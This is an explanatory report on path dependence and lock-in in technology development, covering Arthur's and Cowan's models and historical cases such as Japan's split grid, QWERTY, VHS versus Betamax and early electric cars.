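# Path dependence in technology development: how the identity, motives and timing of innovators shape which technologies arrive first

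## What does it mean to say that technology is path dependent?

A process is path dependent when its outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier events. Japan's electricity supply is an example. In 1895 Tokyo Electric Light installed 50-cycle-a-second generators from the German firm AEG. Two years later Osaka Electric Light installed 60-cycle machines from General Electric of the United States. According to The Japan Times (2011), there is no technical reason to prefer one frequency to the other, and nobody in the 1890s expected the two cities' wires to meet. But each network grew outward from its first machines, so the country still has a 50-cycle east and a 60-cycle west. After the earthquake of March 2011, Tokyo had ten days of rolling blackouts while western Japan had spare power, because the converters between the two halves could carry only about a million kilowatts.

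*Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* (2024) argues that attributing Japan's divided grid to two purchases is a static explanation, because it leaves out everything people did afterwards. In 1923 Matsunaga Yasuzaemon, who ran the utility Tōhō Electric Power, published a book arguing for a single frequency and drew up a plan for a grid joining Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka. Government policy on unification was inconsistent, and the plan failed. A whole region could still switch frequency at that time. In 1922 some 73 per cent of the power in north-east Japan ran at 60 cycles, and the region is on 50 today. The early purchases left later choices open but made them more expensive. Proposals to unify came up again in 1939 and 1945 and failed because of the cost. Hitachi is now building more converters, which are due to start operating by the end of the 2027 financial year.

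### The terms

Paul David, one of the two people who developed the idea in economics, defand defined it in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) by contrast with path-independent processes, whose long-run outcomes don't depend on their early history. For example, a marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it started. When chance plays a part, a process is path independent if the long-run probabilities are the same whatever happened early on. Let P(k | h) be the long-run probability that people use technology k, given an early history h. The process is path dependent if two early histories give different values of P(k | h).

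Many processes in which "history matters" fail this demanding standard. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates processes in which the past affects what happens next from processes in which it affects where things end up. His example is the settlement of the American West. Which regions filled up first depended on whether farmers, trappers or gold-seekers led the way, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Evidence of short-run dependence does not establish long-run dependence, and much writing on the subject conflates the two.

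Contingency is the degree to which an outcome could easily have been different. It usually accompanies path dependence, but the two are distinct. A coin toss is highly contingent but may have no lasting effect, while an event that was almost bound to happen can still shape what comes after it. The best-known examples of path dependence combine an accident with a process that preserves its effects. *Path Dependence* (Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller, 2024) divides such examples into a contingent opening, a period in which an early lead reinforces itself, and lock-in.

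Lock-in is a state in which people keep choosing one technology because of its lead, even if a rival could have served as well or better. David insists that the term is neutral. A system can lock in to the best available option, to one of several equally good ones (as with 50 and 60 cycles), or to one that everybody regrets. In each case, the system stays there until an outside shock dislodges it.

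Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* describes technological determinism as two claims. The first is that technology develops along a predictable path which culture and politics cannot alter, and the second is that technology then organises society. A person can accept the second without the first, for example by believing that the car remade the city but might have turned out quite differently. This report considers only the first claim, taken to mean that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form whoever develops them.

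### Existence, timing, order and form

Saying that an inventor changed the course of technology can mean that they changed whether a technology ever existed, when it arrived, whether it came before or after others, or what form it took. An actor can have a large effect on one of these and hardly any on the others.

Path dependence is easiest to see in the form a technology takes. George Stephenson, the British railway engineer, set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, yet over half the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. Without him, the railway would probably still have arrived at about the same date, but with a different gauge.

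The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses the European discovery of America to show how an individual can affect when a discovery happens. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) argues that, given fifteenth-century ships and European greed and curiosity, somebody would have reached America sooner or later without Columbus, and the continent "would still have been there in exactly the same location". He does not assume that all knowledge works this way, and leaves open whether another civilisation would have arrived at our physics or something unrecognisable.

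Changing the order in which technologies arrive means changing when at least one of them arrives, but it need not change whether they exist or what form they take. Mokyr gives anaesthesia as an example of a technique that people could have developed before anyone thought of it in the mid-nineteenth century. If a surgeon had thought of it in 1790, it would have come before the modern railway instead of after, and it is hard to see why either would have looked different. Two technologies can swap places like this only if neither depends on the other. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent* that a society needs fire before metalworking, metalworking before electricity and electricity before global communications. Even within a single industry, much of the order seems to be changeable. *Technology change* (2012) reports that detailed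 histories of railways, steel, chemicals and genetic informatics show that the sequence in which people solved technical and organisational problems was highly contingent.

Whether a technology exists at all is the hardest thing to change, and the clearest cases are local. Japanese officials and utilities kept their country from ever getting a unified national grid of the kind Germany had laid the basis for by the end of the 1920s. Yet Japan was ahead of almost every other country in electrification. By 1935, 89 per cent of Japanese households had electric power, against 85 per cent in Germany and 68 per cent in the United States. Mokyr's example for the whole world requires removing an entire civilisation. He thinks that if the West had never existed, humanity would probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. He supports this partly by pointing to places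 that rejected or never absorbed Western techniques, but concedes that these places are neither representative nor untouched by the West, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Whether a technology "exists" also depends on whether we mean that somebody has built it once or that large numbers of people use it, a distinction Kelly draws. The German post office demonstrated working video telephones in 1938. AT&T put a commercial version into New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair, attracted about 500 paying subscribers at the peak, and gave up ten years later. A rich and determined early actor could build the technology but not make it widely used. How narrowly one describes a technology matters just as much. Kelly argues in The Technium that telephones were inevitable and the iPhone was not, but this contrast mostly reflects a switch from a broad description to a narrow one.

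### Who, why and when

Innovators differ in who they are and what they know (identity), what they are paid for or care about (motive), and when they start relative to rivals and outside events (timing). Stephenson's gauge came from his identity, since another engineer would have brought other habits. The Japanese and German grids show the effect of motive. Japan's utilities were mainly investor-owned and competed with one another, while Germany's were mainly government-owned and coordinated. Timing explains why Tokyo Electric Light could pick a frequency in 1895 without consulting anybody, whereas a company choosing thirty years later had neighbours to match.

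The effects of identity, motive and timing can be separated in principle. If identity matters, replacing the people changes the result. If motive matters, so does paying the same people for something else, and if timing matters, so does having the same people start five years later with the same aims. Real cases rarely differ in only one of these ways. Germany and Japan differed in regulation and economic ideology as well as in who owned the power stations, so comparing them cannot show how much of the outcome came from motive alone.

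### Counterfactual delay

The usual measure of an innovator's effect on timing is counterfactual delay, which is how much later the technology would have arrived without them. If it arrived in year T, and would have arrived in year T′ without a given person, firm or state, the delay is T′ − T. If it would never have arrived without them, the delay is infinite, and the innovator determined whether the technology exists as well as when it arrived.

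Removing Edison would have delayed the light bulb very little. *Progression of the Inevitable*, another of Kelly's essays, cites a history of the invention that lists 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before him, and suggests that Edison was the last of the "first" inventors. Anaesthesia suggests that the delay can be longer. If a technique was possible for years before anyone thought of it, removing the person who finally did might have delayed it by years more.

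Estimates of how long a technology would have been delayed without its inventor depend on what else is assumed to be missing. Mokyr objects that asking about Edison is the wrong question, because it leaves in place all the knowledge of electricity that Edison and his rivals shared. Without that knowledge as well, the delay may be centuries. Even an inventor who made little difference to timing can have a lasting effect on a technology's form. Stephenson may have brought the railway forward by very little, but his track gauge has lasted two hundred years.

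### Replaying the tape

Nobody can observe T′, so a proper test would require running history again. The best-known statement of that idea comes from biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" by winding evolution back to some point in the distant past, erasing what followed, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result, because even a slight early change would send evolution on a different course.

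People disagree about how similar technology would be if history were replayed. At the determinist end, the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Kelly (2010) reaches a similar view by pointing to multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention. If separate inventors keep converging, he argues, a replay should produce a very similar sequence. *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, by Matt Clancy, who writes the research review New Things Under the Sun, takes a middle position and calls path dependence "probably quite strong, but not without limits". Clancy thinks people can have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms turn up eventually in some form. Mokyr leans further towards contingency.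 He thinks chance plays a part when a society acquires knowledge of nature, when someone turns that knowledge into a technique, and when people choose among the available techniques. The view furthest from determinism applies Gould's claim about animals to technology and holds that a replay would diverge widely, which Clancy thinks goes too far.

He gives reasons for both divergence and convergence. Technologies may diverge because new ones are largely combinations of older ones, the number of possible combinations is enormous, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and then keep it. Technologies may converge because the number of useful combinations may be small, different routes can lead to the same regularities in nature, and human inventors, unlike mutations, can survey the possibilities ahead of them. Who searches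 first and where they look will therefore matter a great deal if there are many good designs to find, but much less if there are few, because most searches will then end at the same ones.

MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* raises an objection to determinism that doesn't depend on replays. It warns that people who believe technology simply arrives will stop taking part in decisions about it. They may well do so, but that is a reason to dislike the belief and doesn't affect whether it is true.

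### Why order can matter for safety

Even if every technology that can be invented eventually will be, as determinists hold, the order in which technologies arrive may matter a great deal. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before the safeguard against it, and each unprotected year carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe during the gap is 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10 per cent. If the safeguard arrived first, there would be no gap, though the same technologies would exist twenty years later. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

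The settlement of California looked inevitable because nothing along the way could stop it for good. David's mathematics shows that if a process has only one state that it can enter and never leave, it ends there whatever its history. If there is a second such state, the process is path dependent, because early events help decide which of the two it ends in. For technology, one such state is a world that has invented everything, and another is a disaster bad enough to end invention.

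Order can also matter in less drastic ways, because whatever comes first sets the conditions for what follows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that in AI, choices of architecture, training data and release policy carry forward into later systems and help determine which risks appear. Its example is the difference between models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek family, and models available only through their developer's servers. If a dangerous ability first appears in a server-only model, the developer can switch off access while others work on a defence, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

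## How can an early lead become permanent?

Stephenson's gauge and Japan's two frequencies lasted because most newcomers had a reason to copy existing users. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive to new users as more people use it. Many technologies don't work this way. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers run out of good dam sites. But when returns do increase, a small lead can grow until nobody chooses anything else, even if an alternative is better.

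### Where increasing returns come from

One way an early lead can become permanent is through learning by doing. Makers and users find out what is wrong with a technology by using it, and later versions include the fixes. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Brian Arthur, an economist who helped develop the idea of path dependence, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once real designs had spent time in the air.

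Network effects don't require the technology to improve, because the benefit comes from other users. Puffert points out that a railway benefits more from its gauge when more connecting railways share it.

People also acquire skills and equipment that work with only one technology. A typist trained on the QWERTY keyboard wants a QWERTY machine, and employers who own such machines want typists who can use them. Pioneers rarely foresee these complements. David notes that the engineers who rushed out IBM's personal computer weren't thinking about how much memory people would need to run a word processor and a spreadsheet together, yet later designers had to work around the original design.

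The remaining source is buyers' expectations. If a technology's value depends on how many people will use it later, buyers try to guess which technology will win, and Arthur warns that even a poorly supported guess can become self-fulfilling. A famous firm can therefore gain an advantage before it has any users.

Falling costs can easily be mistaken for evidence of increasing returns. Margolis and his co-author Stan Liebowitz, the theory's best-known critics, argue that many new technologies become cheaper because of rapid technical progress, not because more people use them. If a product would have become cheaper however few people bought it, its falling price isn't a result of its lead and doesn't help to preserve that lead.

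### Arthur's model

Arthur set out the standard model of this process in a 1983 paper. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected it over six years. The Economic Journal published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, and it has since been cited more than 13,000 times.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each of them picks A or B and keeps it. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. Nobody can afford to wait, and nobody owns either technology. Each person's payoff is their own taste plus r times the number of people already using the technology. Suppose that people value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that r is 1.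 If n_A people already use A and n_B use B, the payoffs are:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway if 8 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, which means that d is greater than 2. So once A leads by three, everybody chooses A, every arrival makes the lead bigger, and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B leads by three. (At a lead of exactly two, people who prefer the technology that is behind are indifferent, and we can assume that they follow their taste.)

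Until somebody is three ahead, each arrival moves d up or down by one with equal probability. This is a random walk between two barriers, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as a case of the gambler's ruin, the old problem of who goes broke first in a coin-tossing game. Let p(d) be the probability that A eventually wins, given a lead of d. After the next arrival the lead is either d + 1 or d − 1, so

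p(d) = ½ p(d + 1) + ½ p(d − 1).

Each value of p(d) is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line. A has lost if d is −3 and won if d is 3, so p(−3) = 0 and p(3) = 1, which gives p(d) = (d + 3)/6. A wins with probability 1/2 from an even start and 5/6 with a head start of two users.

The contest is also likely to be short. If d is the current lead, one side wins after an expected (3 − d)(3 + d) arrivals, or nine from an even start, even though the market might eventually have millions of users. A single buyer who placed the first three orders would decide the outcome for everyone, as the US Navy arguably did for nuclear reactors.

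A head start is worth more when increasing returns are strong relative to people's tastes. If r, the strength of those returns, is 0.1 instead of 1, nobody abandons their preferred technology until the other one leads by 21 users. The same two-user head start then gives a 55 per cent chance of winning, and an even contest lasts 441 arrivals on average.

People's preferences still affect which technology wins. If r is again 1 but 60 per cent of people prefer A, then A wins about 77 per cent of the time from an even start. If B starts two users ahead, A's chance drops to about 37 per cent, so the technology that fewer people prefer becomes more likely to win.

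### Constant and diminishing returns

If r is zero, neither technology ever locks in, because everyone follows their own taste however many people have chosen the other technology, so there are no barriers. A's lead, d, still wanders, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of users, n, so A's market share, ½ + d/2n, tends towards one half. After 10,000 arrivals, a typical lead is about 100 users, which is a share of 50.5 per cent. A head start of two users persists on average, but by then it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the share.

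If r is negative, returns diminish and the barriers limit the lead. With r at −1, people who prefer A switch to B once A is three ahead, so the lead shrinks and can never exceed three. The shares again settle at half each.

Increasing returns don't always end in a monopoly. Arthur shows that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users eventually run out. They can also share it if users' needs differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but could handle only a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different cotton.

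### Why it is hard to undo

Suppose a government in the worked example pays each user of A a subsidy of one unit from the start. People who prefer B now switch to A when it leads by two, and people who prefer A don't switch to B until it leads by four. A's chance of winning from an even start rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the government waits until B leads by 100, someone who prefers A already gets 98 units more from B, and a subsidy of one changes nobody's choice. A subsidy large enough to change choices would send everyone to A. Arthur concludes that governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance by supporting the weaker one are on a "razor-edge", and that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset.

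*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) reports simulations with 20,000 users that support the same conclusion. Changing the strength of the network effect by orders of magnitude usually left the winner in place, and forcing people away from it tended to produce lock-in to the other technology. The worked example shows why weakening the network effect rarely dislodges the winner. If A leads by 10,000 users, r has to fall from 1 to below 0.0002 before anyone's own taste matters again.

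They argue that escape normally takes some force besides the market and the technology, such as a political decision. In David's example, a new technology and a change of regulation worked together. Microwave transmission undermined the regulatory regime for American telephones, and after the break-up of AT&T the industry developed under different rules. A lead that is permanent in the model can therefore end in practice, but a slightly better rival may not be enough to end it.

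### Path dependence as non-ergodicity

David's technical term for path dependence is non-ergodicity, which means that the influence of early history never fades. In Arthur's model, only increasing returns produce it. When r is 0, meaning there are no increasing returns, almost any order of arrivals leads to the same even split between technologies A and B. When r is 1, three early arrivals who all prefer the same technology guarantee that it wins.

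Liebowitz and Margolis associate path dependence with chaos theory, in which tiny differences in starting conditions produce enormous differences later. David says this is wrong, and Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, also keeps the two ideas apart. In Arthur's model, every contest can start from the same position, with no users on either side, and the results differ because of what happens afterward.

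The early events don't have to be accidents either. Arthur defines "historical small events" as those that an observer doesn't know about, and David says that the people who made the famous early choices were mostly acting deliberately and for profit, but weren't thinking about the larger system that others would build around their work.

### Dropping a technology before anyone knows how good it is

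In Arthur's model, everyone knows what each technology is worth to them. Robin Cowan, another economist, studied what happens when people don't know these values. He used the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about one only by playing it instead of the others.

Suppose everyone knows that technology A works 60 per cent of the time. Technology B is new, and is equally likely to work 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time. B's expected success rate is therefore 50 per cent, so people who care only about their own results choose A. Because nobody tries B, nobody learns whether it is better than A.

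A central planner would do better, because a successful trial of B benefits everyone who comes later. If the planner values each use at 90 per cent of the one before, the best plan is to start with B and abandon it as soon as failures outnumber successes. A failure on the first trial cuts the chance that B is good from 1/2 to 1/5, which is too low to justify another trial.

But a good technology can have a bad start. Let q be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes when B is in fact good. Either B fails at once, with probability 0.2, or it succeeds and must then fall back two steps, so

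q = 0.2 + 0.8q².

The applicable solution is q = 1/4, so the planner abandons B, the better technology, one time in four. The planner never returns to it because using A provides no new evidence about B.

In *Tortoises and Hares*, Cowan (1991) reached the same general conclusion with a model in which experience also makes a technology better. Central control raises the expected value of the whole process, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it isn't necessarily the best. Early developers also have an influence that Arthur's model leaves out, because if the first people to try a technology are unlucky or incompetent, their results can put everyone else off it, even without network effects.

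Competition makes experimenting even harder. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that face the same bandit problem and learn only when users choose them. A firm that tries an unproven option risks losing the users it needs to learn from.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

Arthur's and Cowan's models both allow a worse technology to win. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that this proves much less about markets than people think, because writers on the subject run together three situations:

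- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but nobody loses by it. A cathedral clock of 1433 in Florence has hands that turn anticlockwise. Clockmakers had settled on the other direction by about 1550, and either would have done.
- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. The planner who drops a good technology after an unlucky trial is in this position.
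- In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable. Somebody knew, or could have known, that a feasible alternative was worth more than it cost, and people still didn't take it.

They say only avoidable errors are market failures. Cowan's model only partly fits this category, although they put it there because a planner could improve on the market's result. In the example above, people choosing for themselves always miss a good B and the planner misses it a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the missed opportunities are avoidable.

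Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors are rare, and they use one of Arthur's examples to make their case. The first user gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it and overtakes A's at about thirty users. If each person chooses the technology with the higher payoff when they arrive, everybody chooses A. (The order of arrival makes no difference, so this is lock-in without path dependence.) Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if nobody knows these payoffs, the choice of A is unfortunate but not avoidable. If everybody knows them, and each person's payoff depends on how many people eventually join, they can see that B will be better in a large market and all choose it.

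Adopters can all choose the better technology, B, over its rival, A, but foresight alone doesn't guarantee that they will. Everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium too, since a person who expects a hundred others to pick A would do worse as the only user of B. People can therefore know the payoffs and still not know which outcome to expect. In his 1989 paper, Arthur found that rational expectations can even make lock-in worse.

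Their stronger argument is about ownership. Somebody who owned B and knew its future could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones, just as a landowner might offer cheap rents to the first firms in a new industrial district. With 100 users, they calculate, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090, so B should win. (If B's payoff rises in a straight line the second figure seems to be nearer 1,750, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

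This is a fair criticism of applying Arthur's model to products that companies own, since the model assumes there are no owners. However, it depends on B having an owner, and some technologies, such as 50-cycle electricity, had none. If A has an owner and B doesn't, sponsorship makes the worse result more likely. B's owner also has to convince investors. If they think there is only an even chance that B will turn out as promised, and that it will otherwise be worthless, its expected value falls to around 1,000 and A's owner can outbid B's. B's owner also needs rights that last and are hard to evade. Arthur had already noticed that latecomers can design around narrow patents, while patents on a whole approach stop other people from exploring it.

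So sponsorship can rescue a better technology, but the result still depends on who the innovators are, now including their wealth, foresight and legal position.

David replies that the three degrees classify results, whereas path dependence is a property of processes. Even an efficient result can matter to the companies that lost, their workers and the structure of the industry. He also thinks avoidable errors are rare almost by definition, because if people could gain by switching even after paying every cost of organising the switch, they would probably have done so already. Finding few such errors therefore doesn't show that early choices were harmless. Suppose switching to a better technology would bring benefits of 90 but now costs 100. Keeping the existing technology is the right decision today, but people are still 90 worse off than if they had started with the better one.

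Liebowitz and Margolis answer this last point by counting an error as avoidable if somebody could have fixed it at some time in the past. That leaves the case where nobody knew better but somebody could have found out. They are unimpressed by complaints that people should have done more research before committing, since nobody can know what the research would have shown. David takes almost the opposite view. He thinks governments can be most useful in this case, and that they should try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, instead of picking winners.

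David accepts that waiting has a downside, and the bandit example illustrates the trade-off. A planner who values each use at 99 per cent of the one before, instead of 90, will keep trying B until failures outnumber successes by three. This lowers the chance of discarding a good technology from 1/4 to 1/64, but the planner spends an average of five trials on a bad one, instead of fewer than two.

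## Have worse technologies really won because they came first?

Arthur's and Cowan's models show that a worse technology can win. Economists debating whether this has actually happened have mostly looked at consumer products: the typewriter keyboard, the video recorder and the car. A case counts as an avoidable mistake caused by an early lead only if the losing product was better, someone could have known that at the time (otherwise the result was only bad luck), and an early event, rather than price or quality, decided the contest.

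The answer matters a good deal to political arguments about markets. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes the economist Paul Krugman's remark that "in the world of QWERTY one cannot trust markets to get it right".

### QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard famous among economists. It traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer and, by David's count, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. In Sholes's machine, metal typebars swung up and struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see the print. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter again. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 his partner James Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics finished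 the layout.

QWERTY's lead was small at first. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rivals soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row because those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

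David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start, so typists' skills and employers' choice of machines began to reinforce each other. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a new machine was cheap and getting cheaper, so other manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

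As evidence that the system was wrong, he pointed to the layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey designed in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to Dvorak covered the cost of retraining within ten days, and an advertisement in which Apple said people could type 20 to 40 per cent faster with it.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing tests and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy reported in 1944 that typists improved eleven times as fast on Dvorak. According to Galbraith and Kay, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak ran the Navy's study and wrote it up himself, and he stood to earn licence fees if the Navy adopted his patent. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, which explains the reasoning behind his design, describes the experiments as biased at best.

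The report also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on the first and last days of training, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four. If everyone improved by the same amount each day over N days, the first method would measure N − 1 days of improvement and the second only N − 4, because its averages correspond to day 2½ and day N − 1½. The second method therefore left out three days of the QWERTY group's improvement that the first would have counted, and probably more in practice, since learners usually improve fastest at the start.

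In 1956 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, published a better test by Earle Strong. He retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that this took 100 hours. He then gave further training to both this group and an equally able group that had stayed with QWERTY. The Dvorak typists did no better on speed and were less accurate, and Strong advised the government not to switch. His study had only 20 typists, so it could easily have missed a small advantage.

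Dvorak may well have a small advantage over QWERTY. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed found it faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. At 5 per cent, a typist who had spent 100 hours retraining would recover that time only after doing work that would have taken about 2,100 hours at the old speed, which is more than a year of full-time typing. If Apple's figure of 40 per cent had been right, 350 hours' worth of work would have been enough. Staying with QWERTY was therefore sensible for most working typists.

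People who have never learned to type have no old speed to regain, so even a 2 per cent advantage would be worth having if Dvorak keyboards were as common as QWERTY ones. This is the strongest remaining part of David's case, although it is far from his original claim. He has since accused Liebowitz and Margolis of mischaracterising the history of typewriters and video recorders, but that doesn't make the Navy's figures more reliable.

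Galbraith and Kay go further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argue that QWERTY was an excellent design. Sholes's typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when struck in succession, so he put letters that rarely occur together in English next to each other in the ring. Dvorak would have been the worse keyboard on the machines of the 1870s, because it would have produced 2,358 risky pairs in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, compared with 146 for QWERTY.

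They take this as evidence against path dependence, but a layout can solve a problem well and then stay in use after the problem is gone. By their own account, new machines had made the arrangement of the ring much less important by about 1900. They explain QWERTY's survival by saying that it makes typists alternate hands, which is fast, and that it does so better than Dvorak. However, this comparison covers only the ten most common two-letter combinations and the five most common three-letter ones, a small sample of English. They also note that anyone can now change a computer's layout with software, but hardly anyone does. That rules out hardware as the obstacle, but people's habits and the layout of other people's computers still discourage switching.

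An early event probably did decide which keyboard layout won. The evidence that Dvorak's layout was better is weak, and nobody could have known it in the 1890s because the layout didn't exist yet. The alternative available then was the Ideal keyboard, which none of these retraining studies tested.

### VHS and Betamax

Arthur used the victory of VHS over Betamax as another example of lock-in, and people often say the format with the worse picture won. It is an odd example of a head start, because Sony launched Betamax in Japan in 1975, more than a year before its rival JVC launched VHS.

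Sony's early Betamax cassettes recorded for one hour and JVC's early VHS cassettes for two. Most buyers wanted to record television, and an hour is too short for a film. Sony caught up by running the tape at half the speed, which reduced its advantage in picture quality. By then Matsushita, JVC's parent company, had built a four-hour machine for the American firm RCA, which wanted customers to be able to record a whole football game. Buyers could compare recording times in the shop, and they could reasonably prefer two hours of slightly fuzzier video to one hour of sharper video.

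Licensing widened the gap. JVC let other manufacturers influence the format and signed up many of them, so VHS machines soon came from more factories, under more brands and at a wider range of prices. Sony had shown Betamax to JVC and Matsushita before the launch, but only after settling the design, and it found fewer partners. Both formats had owners who could spend money to win early users, as Liebowitz and Margolis say owners will, but JVC competed more effectively.

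Increasing returns were strongest in video rental. A shop with room for one copy of a film would buy it in the format most of its customers owned, which gave the next customer a reason to buy the same kind of machine. But VHS was already outselling Betamax by the end of the 1970s, before film rental became widespread. Rental stock can explain why Betamax nearly disappeared (Sony began selling VHS recorders in 1988) but not why it fell behind. The success of VHS is therefore good evidence that increasing returns can eliminate a competitor, but not that they can save an inferior product.

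### Petrol, steam and electric cars

Petrol cars weren't the early leader either. In 1900 they were only 20 per cent of American car production, and steam and electric cars made up the rest.

An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 1914 closed many of the horse troughs where steam cars filled up with water. Arthur suggested that such accidents had a part in steam's defeat, but this one came too late to be decisive, because Ford was already making around 200,000 petrol cars a year.

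The evidence on electric cars is more than anecdotal. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen assembled data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942, and published the results in Nature Energy in 2021. They describe the work in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not once the researchers adjusted for performance. In the 1910s, electric cars could travel an average of about 90 miles on a charge.

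Early electric cars were hard to charge because private utilities saw little profit in supplying homes, and rural areas had to wait for federal loans in the 1930s. This kept electric car makers in the cities, while other manufacturers chose petrol to suit the conditions of the early 1900s. Taalbi and Nielsen find that the industry was essentially committed to petrol by the 1910s and didn't return to electric cars as the grid spread.

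Taalbi and Nielsen then used their statistical model to simulate a history in which the grid grew at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. That was enough to make the market favour electric cars, especially in big cities. With the 20-year shift, electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 per cent of the market, according to Bakker's (2021) commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*. Bakker estimates that carbon dioxide emissions could have fallen by 60 per cent per car, while Taalbi and Nielsen give a figure of up to 75 per cent per mile travelled in 1940. Taalbi and Nielsen find a divided market most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

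The simulated market shares depend on how well the model isolates the effect of electricity, because cities had shorter journeys and better roads as well as power stations, and these also suited electric cars. The simulation also shifts a whole country's electricity supply by two decades, a much bigger change than a different inventor or a few early sales. Even so, it is the best evidence in these three cases that a different order of events would have produced a different winner. The order that mattered was that of the car and the grid, which depended on each other, and petrol won because the infrastructure for electric cars was late.

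The electric car may have been better than the petrol car for city driving, but it wasn't for a trip across Kansas. Much of the case against petrol now rests on climate change, which buyers and manufacturers in 1905 had no reason to consider. Their choice looks regrettable today, but it is hard to call it an avoidable error.

### Lock-in in the laboratory

In an experiment, the experimenter decides which product is better, so that isn't in dispute. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had 80 participants, in groups of four, choose between two platforms over 15 rounds. Each participant was one of two types, like buyers and sellers, and earned more when the other type joined their platform and less when their own type did. For the first five rounds only one platform was open, usually the worse one. After that, everyone could choose either platform in every round.

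*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) repeated the experiment and gives the payoffs. In one version, each player earns 9 points a round after fees if all four use platform A and 7 if all four use B. If everyone is on B, a player who moves to A alone gets only 1, so in theory the group could stay on B for good.

In Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), Hossain and Morgan report sixty contests between a better and a worse platform, in which no group got stuck on the worse one. Even in the slowest cases, when the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it took only four rounds to reach 90 per cent of the market, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

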